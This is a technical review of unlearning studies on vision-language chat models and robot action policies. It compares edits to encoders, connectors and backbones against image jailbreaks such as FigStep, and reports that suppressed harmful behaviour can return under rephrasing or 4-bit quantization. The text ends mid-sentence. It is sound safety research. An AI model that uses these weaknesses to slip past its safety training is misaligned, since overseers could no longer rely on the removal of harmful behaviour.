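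In IDEFICS, a typed request passes through the feed-forward layers of the connector's blocks, but the text scores were unchanged there too. This suggests that the adapters sat only on the attention layers, where a prompt without a picture has nothing to attend to. In InstructBLIP, the text scores changed, and Llama Guard flagged 27.8 percent of the answers after the connector edit, up from 15.3 percent. Either the typed requests reached the connector, perhaps with a blank picture attached, or the answers vary from one test to the next.

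The unedited LLaVA model is better evidence for their conclusion. It complied with 73.6 percent of the text probes without using its encoder or projector. The backbone can therefore produce harmful answers by itself and must store whatever knowledge those answers contain. This does not explain why the model complies when a request comes with a picture.

For image requests, the results differ by model. In IDEFICS, editing only the connector cut the ASR from 76.5 to 3.5 percent while the backbone's weights stayed frozen. Llama Guard flagged fewer answers after the connector edit (6.5 percent) than after the backbone edit (10.0 percent). Stopping most image attacks on this model therefore does not require editing the backbone's weights. But the connector in IDEFICS is a set of blocks between the backbone's layers, so editing it also changes the computation inside the backbone.

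In InstructBLIP, the encoder edit had a much larger effect than the connector edit, whereas in LLaVA the connector edit had the larger effect. The encoder edit in InstructBLIP lowered the ASR by 63 points when measured with the phrase list, but by only 9 when measured with Llama Guard, which had classified most of the original answers as harmless. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore be a change from one kind of harmless answer to another.

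### Adapter size

The parts also differ in how much the training changed them. Balaji and colleagues measured this for each adapter as

‖BA‖ · α/r

which is the overall size of the change that the adapter makes to its weight matrix, and added up the results within each part. When they edited only the connector, the total was 13 for LLaVA, 60 for InstructBLIP and 162 for IDEFICS. For the backbones it was between 275 and 356. LLaVA's projector may have failed to stop the attacks because it is small, and not because the behaviour has nothing to do with it.

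Balaji and colleagues offer much the same explanation, but it weakens their claim about where the behaviour resides. If an edit works better in the backbone because the backbone has more room for change, its success is weak evidence that the behaviour is stored there.

Size doesn't explain everything either. InstructBLIP's connector changed more than four times as much as LLaVA's, yet editing it removed only 7 percent of the successful image attacks, compared with 36 percent in LLaVA. The connector in IDEFICS changed about half as much as a backbone, which contradicts Balaji and colleagues' statement that the backbones changed by an order of magnitude more than any connector. The measure also describes how far training moved the weights, not how far it could have. All twelve runs used rank 32, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of location.

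### Joint edits and repeated runs

Balaji and colleagues found no consistent benefit from editing the connector along with the backbone. They describe the two results for InstructBLIP as identical, but in their table the ASR on image requests is 0.4 percent after the backbone edit and 88.5 percent after the joint edit, which is almost the same as with no edit. On the text probes, the ASR is 2.8 and 91.7 percent, respectively.

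This result is weak evidence of where the behaviour is located. A joint edit can do anything a backbone edit can, since the connector's adapters can stay at zero. If the joint edit does much worse, the fault is in the training, or possibly in the evaluation or the table.

Training the projector and backbone together can be unstable, as Garg and colleagues found when they trained LLaVA's projector alongside adapters on its backbone. The gradient for each of the projector's two layers grows with the weights of the other, so large weights in one layer lead to large updates in the other. Garg and colleagues prevented this by passing each weight change through a sine function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. This instability is only a possible explanation here, because InstructBLIP has a different connector, and the joint edit of LLaVA, which does have this projector, worked well.

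For IDEFICS, the joint edit left an attack success rate of 36.1 percent on the text probes (26 of 72), compared with 4.2 percent (3 of 72) for the backbone edit. Balaji and colleagues suggest that changing the connector interfered with the transfer from images to text. But in an earlier, separate experiment with the same data and stated settings, they ran the backbone edit on IDEFICS and it left 31.9 percent (23 of 72). The interaction term is about −32 points with the later backbone run and −4 with the earlier one.

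The two runs also had different side effects. Accuracy on questions about photographs was 23.7 percent in the original model, 11.5 percent after one run and 28.5 percent after the other. Balaji and colleagues attribute the drop to the way IDEFICS mixes images into every part of the backbone, but the other run used the same design and showed no drop.

LLaVA's two backbone runs were much closer, at 40.3 and 44.4 percent on the text probes. The joint edit reached 26.4 percent, an interaction of +18 points, even though the projector isn't used to answer typed requests. The improvement must come from the backbone's adapters, which either learned something different because the projector was changing at the same time or happened to train better in that run.

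Unlearning results can vary this much between runs. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated their unlearning experiments with five random seeds and scored each model between 0 and 1 for refusing unsafe requests while still answering safe ones. The standard deviation was below 0.06 for most settings. But one baseline, which replaced a random 75 percent of the pictures with captions, scored 0.826 in the run used for the main comparison and averaged only 0.693, with a standard deviation of 0.163. Balaji and colleagues report one run for each of their twelve edits.

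### From text to images and from images to text

If the bottleneck idea is right, unlearning should carry over between text and images in both directions, because both kinds of request go through the same backbone. Balaji and colleagues tested this by editing only the backbone, once with harmful text and once with harmful images.

Text unlearning carried over well to FigStep, where the ASR on the phrase list fell from 85.6 to 0.9 percent in LLaVA, from 96.6 to 4.4 percent in InstructBLIP and from 92.6 to 0 percent in IDEFICS. The drop in IDEFICS is less impressive than it looks, because Llama Guard had flagged only 0.3 percent of its answers as harmful before the unlearning, so there was almost no harmful behaviour to remove.

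Image unlearning stopped nearly all of the image attacks but carried over to text unevenly. InstructBLIP ended at 3.1 percent on the text probes, IDEFICS at 31.9 percent and LLaVA at 40.3 percent. Balaji and colleagues attribute the difference to the connectors. InstructBLIP compresses each picture into 32 vectors, which they think ties images and text closely together. LLaVA puts hundreds of image vectors next to the text, so the backbone can learn to treat the two separately.

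Three models are too few to test this explanation, and the result for IDEFICS depends on which run one counts. The difference between the models could also come from how their language models were trained, rather than from their connectors. InstructBLIP's developers kept its language model frozen while they trained the Q-Former, so the connector had to produce vectors that an ordinary text model could already use. LLaVA's developers trained the backbone on images, so it could have developed separate ways of handling them.

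The two directions also used different tests. FigStep contains openly harmful requests, but some of the text probes are questions that a careful model could reasonably answer, such as one about the thermite reaction and its uses in demolition. The phrase list counts any answer without a refusal as a successful attack. Before unlearning, Llama Guard flagged only about half as many of LLaVA's answers as the phrase list did. Some of the remaining 40 percent is therefore probably harmless.

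Yao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by taking unsafe requests about pictures and preparing a second version of each with a caption in place of the picture. With 341 examples in each form, unlearning on the text version raised the share of unsafe requests that LLaVA-1.5 refused or answered irrelevantly from 28.7 to 47.6 percent, while unlearning on the originals raised it only to 32.6 percent. A larger mixture of both forms raised it to 97.5 percent, but also raised the share of safe requests that the model refused or answered irrelevantly from 10.6 to 35.1 percent. Text does seem to be the better way to teach a model not to give harmful answers, even when the requests come with pictures.

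For facts, the direction reverses, and unlearning with pictures carried over better than unlearning with text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, made Qwen3-VL-8B forget facts about 250 well-known people, places and works. Each question had two versions, one naming the subject in text and one showing a picture of it. In the strongest setting, text unlearning cut accuracy from 85.1 to 49.8 percent on text questions, but only from 82.6 to 71.0 percent on picture questions. Picture unlearning cut accuracy to 45.2 percent on picture questions and 62.9 percent on text questions. *MLLMEraser* (2025) similarly reports that steering activations at run time along an "erasure direction" built from text alone removed only part of the targeted information.

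A likely reason is that the two tasks share different things across modalities. A request for bomb instructions leads to much the same harmful answer as text or as a picture, so a model that has learned to avoid that answer is safer with either input. A fact about a singer can be reached through the singer's name or face, and training on the name may weaken only the link between the name and the fact.

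How the model learned the information may also matter. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, taught Gemma 3 the names of 100 invented people from either pictures or descriptions. The model had trouble forgetting a name when the unlearning used the other modality. This would help explain why unlearning with text works well against harmful answers, which a backbone mostly learns from text. It fits the case of facts about famous people less well, since a model presumably learns most of those from text too.

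### What changed inside the backbone

To find out why transfer worked in one direction and not the other, Balaji and colleagues compared the backbones before and after unlearning. Text and image unlearning changed largely the same layers. The correlation between their patterns of change was 0.55 in LLaVA and 0.71 in IDEFICS, and the last eight of the 32 layers changed most. The location of the weight changes therefore can't explain the asymmetry.

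They then looked at the activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X holds one layer's activations for one input in the original model, and Y holds the same for the edited model, after subtracting the average activation from each. A CKA of 1 means the inputs keep the same arrangement relative to each other. Balaji and colleagues used 100 inputs of each kind, harmful and safe, text and image. CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped in the last ones, mostly for harmful inputs of the kind used in training.

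This suggests that unlearning left most of the processing unchanged and altered what the model does with the result near the end. Consistent with this, the same study found that much of the suppressed behaviour returned when the requests were presented differently.

In five of the six comparisons, a larger change in the activations for the other modality went with better transfer. The exception was text unlearning in LLaVA, where the ASR on FigStep fell to about 1 percent while CKA for harmful images stayed at 0.95. Balaji and colleagues infer that the edit moved a decision boundary at the output without changing how the model represents the images. However, a high CKA doesn't show that the representations stayed the same. CKA subtracts the average activation first, so it would stay at exactly 1 if unlearning added the same vector, such as a uniform push towards refusal, to the activations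 of every harmful image.

### Choosing which blocks to train

Balaji and colleagues also tried to improve the transfer by training only some of the backbone's adapters. Their method, CrossInf, ranks blocks, each of which is one adapted matrix in one layer, such as the query matrix in layer 15. The ranking uses an influence function, which estimates how training on one example would affect the model's loss on another.

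Suppose the forget set consists of images and the aim is to make the model safer on text as well. For each block, CrossInf computes the gradients for 100 examples from the forget set and 50 text examples, and reduces each gradient to two numbers, its size for the adapter's matrix A and its size for B. These numbers form the rows of two tables, G_f for the forget set and G_c for the text. The score S of the block is then

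IF = −G_c C⁻¹ G_fᵀ, with C = G_fᵀG_f / n + λI

S = Σ |IF_ij|

Here n is the number of forget examples, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps C invertible. The entry IF_ij estimates how strongly forget example j affects text example i through this block. CrossInf selects the blocks with the highest scores (the top 50 percent in LLaVA and the top 30 percent in the other two models), freezes the rest and runs the usual unlearning. It uses the text examples only to choose the blocks, and the scoring adds less than 9 percent to the training time.

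The score uses only the sizes of the gradients, so it doesn't show whether the gradients from the two sets of examples point in the same direction. A block scores highly when both sets produce large gradients, even if a change that helps on images would do harm on text. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the most influential neuron in each layer instead of scoring whole blocks, and it scores neurons separately for text and images.

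On the text probes, CrossInf looks very good according to Llama Guard and mediocre according to the phrase list:

| Model | All blocks, phrase list / Llama Guard | CrossInf, phrase list / Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.3 / 13.9 | 43.1 / 1.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.1 / 2.8 | 5.9 / 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 31.9 / 9.7 | 27.8 / 0.0 |

With CrossInf, the number of LLaVA answers flagged by Llama Guard fell from 10 to 1. This is probably not luck, since the figure was also low when CrossInf kept the top 10 or 30 percent of the blocks. For IDEFICS, there is less improvement to explain, because the second ordinary backbone run had already reached 4.2 and 1.4 percent without selecting blocks. That run also recovered most of the accuracy on photographs that Balaji and colleagues credit to CrossInf. They compare CrossInf with training all the blocks, but not with training the same number of randomly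 chosen blocks, so it is hard to say how much choosing blocks by score contributes.

### Automatic judges and human raters

The two judges disagree about LLaVA because of how it answered after CrossInf. When asked how to build a bomb, it said it didn't know but the user could surely find out on the internet, then repeated this seven times. It answered other requests by echoing the question or repeatedly saying it was confused. None of these answers contains a phrase on the refusal list, so the judge that uses the list counts them as successful attacks, while Llama Guard correctly classifies them as harmless.

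Balaji and colleagues rightly treat this as a weakness of the phrase list, but a model that gets stuck in loops has not learned to refuse properly either. Its accuracy on photographs hardly changed, but damage of this kind would show up in its ordinary text abilities, which they did not test after image unlearning.

The phrase list can also count a harmful answer as a refusal, because it includes words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" that can appear in a warning given with the instructions. This may be why the backbone edit of IDEFICS has an ASR of 0 on the phrase list for image requests, while Llama Guard flags 10 percent of the same answers as unsafe.

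Llama Guard misses many harmful answers, especially after unlearning. In one case, a user asked for an undetectable poison for a murder mystery, and LLaVA named two poisons and suggested how to hide them. Llama Guard classified the answer as safe, but all three human raters called it unsafe. A fall from 10 flagged answers to 1 could therefore partly mean that the harmful answers had become harder to recognise.

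The human raters confirmed that unlearning works to a considerable degree. By their labels, the ASR fell by 36 points, and this figure barely changed with how Balaji and colleagues counted the borderline answers. The three raters' agreement on safe versus unsafe was 0.77 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For pairs of raters, however, the paper gives kappas of only about 0.54. The two figures should be close if they describe the same labels, so the lower one may include the borderline category.

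The raters labelled a sample of answers pooled from different models and experiments. Their labels support the overall effect of unlearning, but the comparison between encoder, connector and backbone edits relies on the two automatic judges.

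## Removing an unsafe action from a robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that controls a robot. It takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", and outputs a movement instead of a sentence. Roboticists call it a policy because it picks each action from what the camera currently shows. Unlike a chat model, a robot policy always receives an image, so an edit to the vision encoder or projector can affect everything it does.

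### From camera image to movement

Much of the research uses OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) built it by training an existing VLM on 970,000 robot demonstrations. It has the same three parts as LLaVA, except that it uses two vision encoders. SigLIP learned to match images with captions, as CLIP did, while DINOv2 adds finer spatial detail. For each patch, the model joins the two encoders' vectors into one. The projector converts the result for a Llama 2 backbone, which processes it together with the instruction.

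The backbone outputs each movement as seven action tokens, one for each of the numbers that describe the change in the hand's position and angle and the state of the gripper. Kim and colleagues divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and used the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary to represent them. Because the backbone predicts these action tokens one after another, as it would predict text, unlearning methods for language models need little change to work on it.

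LLaVA's training kept the vision encoder frozen, but Kim and colleagues found that a robot policy needs the encoder to be trained too. When they adapted OpenVLA to a new robot, it succeeded 69.7 percent of the time with all weights trained, compared with 47.0 percent with the encoder frozen. OpenVLA's own robot training also changed the encoder, the projector and the language backbone, so a bad action could come from any of them.

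### Three possible causes of a bad action

*VLA-Forget*, by Ranjan and Polyzou, gives the example of a robot that grasps the red cup when someone asks for the blue one. Ranjan and Polyzou trace three possible causes to different parts of the model. The encoder may have produced vectors that barely distinguish the two colours. The encoder may have distinguished them, but the projector linked the word "blue" to the wrong object. Or the backbone may have learned to send the arm to that side of the table whatever the instruction.

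The projector is unlikely to contain the link between word and object because it does not receive the instruction. It can only change how easily the backbone matches the vectors of blue things with the word.

Studies have documented robot policies repeating habitual actions after the scene or instruction changes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, removed the salad dressing from a simulated scene, and the policy still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed the empty gripper. The policy also carried out its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Across four models in simulation, the arm went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. Linear probes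 could still identify the requested object from the models' activations, so the models had encoded the new instruction even though it rarely controlled the arm.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates why π0.5, a vision-language-action model with a separate module for generating movements, often fails to reach a requested object that has been moved. The gripper reached the object in its new place in only 29 of 200 trials. The instruction can influence the movement by two routes. Information about the object's name can enter the image vectors, which then pass the object's location to the movement module, or the movement module can read the instruction directly. Blocking the route through the image vectors reduced the number of successful reaches from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places and the direct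 route blocked, the model reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials.

The direct route therefore produces a tendency to move to where the object was during training, and this tendency competes with the current visual input. Both routes come after the encoder and the projector, so comparing the encoder, the projector and the language backbone would locate the tendency and the correct use of vision in the same part.

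### How VLA-Forget chooses and edits layers

VLA-Forget uses a boundary set in addition to a forget set and a retain set, to guard against forgetting too much. The boundary set contains examples that closely resemble those in the forget set but in which the robot behaves acceptably, such as a scene with a similar table and a slightly different instruction.

The method then scores the layers. For a layer l of the encoder or the projector, let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient on the retain set. The score is

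φ(l) = ‖g_f‖ / (‖θ_l‖ + ε) · (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))^α

Here θ_l stands for the layer's weights, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and α is 1. The fraction is large if a small relative change to the layer would affect the unwanted action a lot. The second factor accounts for side effects on the wanted actions. Forgetting means raising the loss on the forget set, so if the two gradients point the same way, forgetting would damage the wanted actions too, and the score is zero. The factor is 1 if the gradients are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions, in which case forgetting would help the wanted actions. The score resembles one in *RAZOR* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), an earlier unlearning method for image models.

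For the backbone, VLA-Forget uses the simpler ratio of gradient sizes, ‖g_f‖ / (‖g_r‖ + ε). This ratio ignores the gradients' direction, so a backbone layer can rank highly even if changing it would harm the wanted actions. The method selects two layers in the encoder, two in the projector, and three or four in the backbone. There is little choice in the projector, which has two layers according to *OpenVLA* and three according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025).

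Training combines four losses. With p₀ for the original model's probabilities and p_θ for the edited model's, they are

L_retain = CE(x_r, y_r) + β · KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ; x_r)

L_forget = CE(x_f, y_f)

L_mismatch = KL(p_θ ‖ p₀; x_f)

L_feat = ‖h_V − h_V⁰‖² + γ‖h_P − h_P⁰‖²

The retain loss keeps the model accurate on the wanted actions and close to its original predictions. The forget loss measures how badly the model predicts the unwanted action, and the mismatch loss measures how far it has moved from its original predictions on the forget set. The feature loss compares the outputs of late encoder layers (h_V) and of the projector (h_P) with their original values, on the retain and boundary sets. Training lowers

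L = L_retain + λ_feat L_feat − λ_f L_forget − λ_m L_mismatch

where the λs are weights. The two terms with minus signs push the model away from the old action without giving it a new one. Balaji and colleagues trained their models towards a fixed refusal, but this loss has no equivalent, such as stopping the arm. A robot that has unlearned a movement towards someone's hand may do something else that nobody chose.

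VLA-Forget trains LoRA adapters in three stages, first on the chosen encoder layers, then on the projector, and finally on the upper layers of the backbone. It freezes the adapters from each stage before starting the next. When the gradients of two losses have a negative dot product, it subtracts from one gradient the component that opposes the other. If the model has not forgotten enough in the last stage, the method adds the backbone layer with the next highest ratio. It stops early if the results are good enough.

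### Seven combinations of parts

Ranjan and Polyzou applied the method to OpenVLA, editing all seven possible combinations of the vision encoder, projector and language backbone, including each part alone. This is the fullest comparison of single-module and joint edits in this field.

They report six measures. The forget score is the cross-entropy on the forget set, and the retain score is the negative cross-entropy on the retain set, so higher is better for both. A raw cross-entropy of 93 would mean that the model gives the old action tokens a typical probability of e⁻⁹³, so both scores must be on some other scale. The two accuracy drops, which are easier to interpret, measure how much the share of correctly predicted action tokens falls after editing. The drop should be large on the forget set and small on the retain set. Task success is the share of trials in which the robot completes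 its task. The violation rate is the share of safety trials in which it does something forbidden, moves towards the wrong object, or carries on when the instruction should have stopped it.

| Part edited | Forget score | Retain score | Accuracy drop, forget set | Accuracy drop, retain set | Task success | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| encoder | 85 | 82 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 65 | 12 |
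| projector | 82 | 89 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 75 | 15 |
| backbone | 90 | 88 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 74 | 8 |
| encoder and projector | 88 | 86 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 72 | 10 |
| projector and backbone | 92 | 90 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 77 | 6 |
| encoder and backbone | 93 | 87 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 70 | 6 |
| all three | 93 | 91 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 78 | 5 |

Of the three single edits, the backbone edit gives the lowest violation rate. Compared with editing the backbone alone, also editing either the vision encoder or the projector lowers the rate by 2 points, and editing all three parts lowers it by 3.

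Many of these differences are within the noise. For their main results, Ranjan and Polyzou report a typical standard deviation of 1 to 3 points over five training runs. If that spread applies here and each figure averages five runs, a standard deviation of 2 points gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between two figures. The 1-point gap between editing all three parts and editing only the projector and backbone could easily be chance, but the 4-point gap between editing the backbone and editing the encoder probably isn't.

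The effect on ordinary tasks is larger. Adding the encoder to the backbone edit lowers task success from 74 to 70 percent, and adding the projector as well raises it to 78, possibly because the projector has to adjust to the edited encoder's changed output vectors. Even with all three parts edited, the model loses 21 points of accuracy on actions it should have kept. This figure overstates the effect on the robot's movement, because a token counts as wrong even if it is only one bin off, which hardly changes the movement.

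The results come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recorded robot demonstrations. The recordings don't change in response to the policy's actions, and Ranjan and Polyzou don't explain how they measured task success on them.

### Is the behaviour distributed?

Ranjan and Polyzou conclude that the unwanted behaviour is distributed across perception, the link between image and language, and action generation, and that editing one part is often insufficient. They do not report the unedited model's violation rate in their text or tables, so it is unclear how much each edit reduced violations. The projector edit, for example, would have done almost nothing if the original rate was 16 percent, but would have removed three quarters of the violations if it was 60 percent.

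The accuracy drops are measured against the unedited model, so they can be used to test the claim. On the forget set, accuracy falls by 75 points when only the projector is edited, 85 when only the backbone is edited, and 86 when both are. The interaction term for the projector and backbone is therefore 86 − 75 − 85 = −74 points. It is −76 for the encoder and backbone, and −71 for the encoder and projector.

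This interaction is close to the −75 of the invented chain model, in which a single edit anywhere was enough, and does not match the two-route model. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, which pushes the interaction down here too, but that does not explain why each edit had such a large effect on its own. Exact-token prediction is easy to disrupt, so the drops in accuracy probably overstate how much of the physical behaviour disappeared.

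The violation rates are consistent with the same pattern. If V is the unedited model's unknown violation rate, the interaction is 14 − V for the encoder and backbone, and 17 − V for each of the two pairs that include the projector. All three are negative if V is above 17. V probably is above 17, because even the weakest unlearning method in the study left a rate of 17 percent.

The gains from editing more parts of the model may shrink because there is little left to remove. Plain gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, damaged the policy enough to reduce task success to 40 percent, but still left a violation rate of 5 percent. Moving towards the wrong object counts as a violation, so some violations may be accidents that have little to do with the behaviour in the forget set.

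The strength of the edit matters more than the choice of parts. Editing all three parts at a tenth of the usual learning rate leaves a violation rate of 11 percent, compared with 8 percent from editing only the backbone at the usual rate. Editing all three at ten times the usual rate leaves 3 percent, but task success falls to 62 percent. A stronger backbone edit, or one covering more than a few layers, might therefore have reached 5 percent by itself. Backbone edits alone stopped nearly all image attacks in the chat models that Balaji and colleagues tested.

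Calling the behaviour "distributed" is accurate if it means that the behaviour passes through the vision encoder, the projector and the language backbone, and that an edit to any of them can disrupt it. The data show that a joint edit removes slightly more of the behaviour and does less damage to other tasks than editing one part alone. They don't show that several parts must change, or that each part stores a share of the behaviour.

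The staged training also contributes to this. When Ranjan and Polyzou trained all three parts at once, the violation rate was 6 percent and task success was 74 percent, about the same as for the backbone alone. Leaving out the feature loss did not change the violation rate but lowered task success to 69 percent.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a model needs less memory. Developers often use it to run a large model on a robot's own computer. It is also a test of whether forgetting lasts, because it rounds the weights:

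Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits and Δ is the step size. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.33 to 0.34. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so the old and new values round to about 0.331 and 0.338, which preserves the edit. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and the edit is lost.

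*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that language models unlearned with methods that try to preserve other abilities retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they should have forgotten, and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. These methods keep weight changes small to avoid damage elsewhere, so rounding easily undoes the changes. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds that small rounding errors along some especially sensitive directions in weight space are enough to undo the forgetting.

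Ranjan and Polyzou quantized OpenVLA after unlearning with their method and four others. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, SalUn retrains only the most important weights, and NPO is a gentler version of gradient ascent that limits how much the model changes. The table gives violation rates in percent.

| Method | Before quantization | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 17 | 19 | 23 |
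| SalUn | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| gradient ascent | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| NPO | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| VLA-Forget | 5 | 6 | 8 |

VLA-Forget has the lowest rates after quantization. Ranjan and Polyzou say that quantization weakened forgetting for every method. The forget score did get worse for every method, but SalUn's violation rate fell. Ranjan and Polyzou quantized only the version with all three parts edited, so the test does not show whether joint edits survive quantization better than edits to a single part.

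The advantage may also come from the adapters. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, found that unlearning survived 4-bit rounding better with LoRA than with retraining all the weights, because adapters tolerate higher learning rates and so make larger changes. They merged the adapters into the weights before rounding. If the adapters stay separate at full precision, rounding doesn't change the edit, and the test is much easier to pass. Ranjan and Polyzou do not say whether they merged the adapters before rounding, but their written procedure puts the quantization test before an optional merging step.

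Quantization can also change a robot's behaviour without restoring a removed action. On a real robot, Kim and colleagues measured a success rate of 71.3 percent for the unquantized OpenVLA, 58.1 percent with 8 bits and 71.9 percent with 4 bits. They attribute the 8-bit result to slow inference, because that version could choose only 1.2 actions per second on their hardware, while the robot's controller was set up for five. A fair test of forgetting should therefore compare the edited model with the unedited one at the same precision and speed.

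### Repaired behaviour and remaining traces

Ranjan and Polyzou acknowledge that their method does not guarantee erasure and depends on well-chosen examples. They tested it on benchmark tasks, which may miss errors that build up over a long task or occur only on real robots. They expect repeated unlearning requests to make the model less stable. They also leave open whether the method removes knowledge or only suppresses its expression.

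A study of real robots suggests how large that difference can be. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 and two smaller policies on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 of which taught the robot to release it in the wrong place. They then tried to remove the effect of those 30 and compared the results with policies trained only on the other 100.

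π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 20 trials when trained on all 130 demonstrations, and in 19 when trained without the bad ones. An edit that redirected the arm towards correct movements raised the original policy's successes to 17, ordinary further training on the good demonstrations raised them to 18, and gradient ascent raised them to only 8. Li and colleagues then tested whether the policy's losses on individual demonstrations could still be used to identify which ones it had trained on. The test scored a perfect 1.000 before and after every edit, compared with 0.558, close to chance, for policies trained without the bad demonstrations.

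The edits had stopped the behaviour, but clear traces of the training remained in the weights. The success of ordinary further training also matters for VLA-Forget, whose retain loss provides the same kind of training. Ranjan and Polyzou did not compare VLA-Forget with further training on the retain set alone, so some of its effect may come from that training rather than from unlearning.

A high forget score does not guarantee that an edit has changed the robot's behaviour. In one of the smaller policies, Li and colleagues found an edit that raised the loss on the bad demonstrations by 32 times the amount needed to match retraining but did not change the robot's actions.

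### Unlearning sparse features

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) chooses what to unlearn by looking at activations instead of scoring layers. It studies state hallucination, in which a robot acts as if something had happened when it hadn't. For example, a gripper closes on air, moves across the table empty and opens over the plate.

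They start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features out of a large set, in this case at most 100 out of 4,096. They apply it to the activations at the positions of the image vectors in several layers of the backbone, and average each feature over a region of the picture, such as the gripper or the target object. For each trial they take the feature's highest value over time. A feature j in region r then gets the score

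s(r, j) = m_HF − ½(m_CS + m_NF)

where m is the average over failed trials with a hallucination (HF), successful trials without one (CS), or failed trials without one (NF). Including the ordinary failures helps to separate hallucination from failure in general. After a further adjustment that penalizes features linked to success, Lee and colleagues select five features to suppress. They also select five that are most active in successful trials. They then train LoRA adapters to lower the first group on failed trials and raise the second on successful ones.

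In OpenVLA, the method cut the share of simulated trials with a hallucination from 70 to 44 percent and raised task success from 26 to 58 percent. In π0.5, hallucinations fell from 40 to 22.9 percent and success rose from 41.9 to 54.3 percent. Gradient ascent made both models worse, and OpenVLA then failed every task. In 50 trials on a real robot arm, the method raised the share of successes without a hallucination by an average of 20 points. It preserved an average of 89 percent of the previously successful tasks and hallucination-free steps, but the rest went wrong.

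Lee and colleagues compare their method only with gradient ascent because they say they know of no earlier unlearning baseline for robot policies, although VLA-Forget had come out six months before. They also do not compare edits to different parts of the model. They take their features from positions inside the backbone that carry the output of the encoder and the projector, so a feature that activates before a false grasp may reflect an error from any of the three.

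## Making the vision encoder safer on its own

Unlike OpenVLA, many chat models use a pretrained vision encoder, usually from CLIP, without changing it. Researchers can therefore repair the encoder once and use it in several models.

### CLIP's two encoders

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which learned from 400 million images with captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. To classify a picture x, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest:

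answer = arg max_k cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k))

Here t_k is the sentence for answer k, and cos measures how similar the directions of two vectors are. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the particular classes. The same comparison can find the best caption for a picture or the best picture for a caption, which is called retrieval.

LLaVA and other models, such as OpenFlamingo, use the same frozen CLIP image encoder (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Robust CLIP*). This makes CLIP a good test of single-module edits. If researchers edit the image encoder and put it back into LLaVA with the same projector and backbone, any change in the answers must come from the encoder. But an edit that works well on CLIP may do so because of CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use.

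### Safe-CLIP

CLIP's training images came from the web and included pornography and violence. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) tried to make both of CLIP's encoders ignore such content. They needed examples in groups of four: a safe image v with its caption t, and an unsafe version of each, v* and t*. No such dataset existed, so they trained Llama 2 on 100 pairs of captions to rewrite safe captions as unsafe ones, then used an image generator to create images from the unsafe captions. The resulting dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 groups. In a check of 1,000 groups, human raters judged 89.6 percent of the generated captions and 73.2 percent of the generated images to be unsafe.

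For the image encoder V, with V₀ as a frozen copy of the original, two of the training losses are

L_redirect = −cos(V(v*), V₀(v))

L_preserve = −cos(V(v), V₀(v))

The first loss moves an unsafe picture's embedding to where the original encoder puts its safe counterpart. The second keeps the embeddings of safe pictures where they were. The text encoder has matching losses, and two further losses do the same between images and captions.

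Poppi and colleagues then gave each model real pictures of nudity and a mixture of safe and unsafe captions to choose from. CLIP chose an unsafe caption for 65.6 percent of the pictures and Safe-CLIP for 28.8 percent. A similar model trained on DataComp still chose one for 61.4 percent, even though that data had been filtered for explicit content.

### Flipping weights instead of training

D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, looked for a way to make CLIP safer without training. Their method, UWM, starts by running 400 ViSU groups for each of 20 types of unsafe content through the model. For the weight θ_ij, which connects input unit i of a layer to output unit j, it computes

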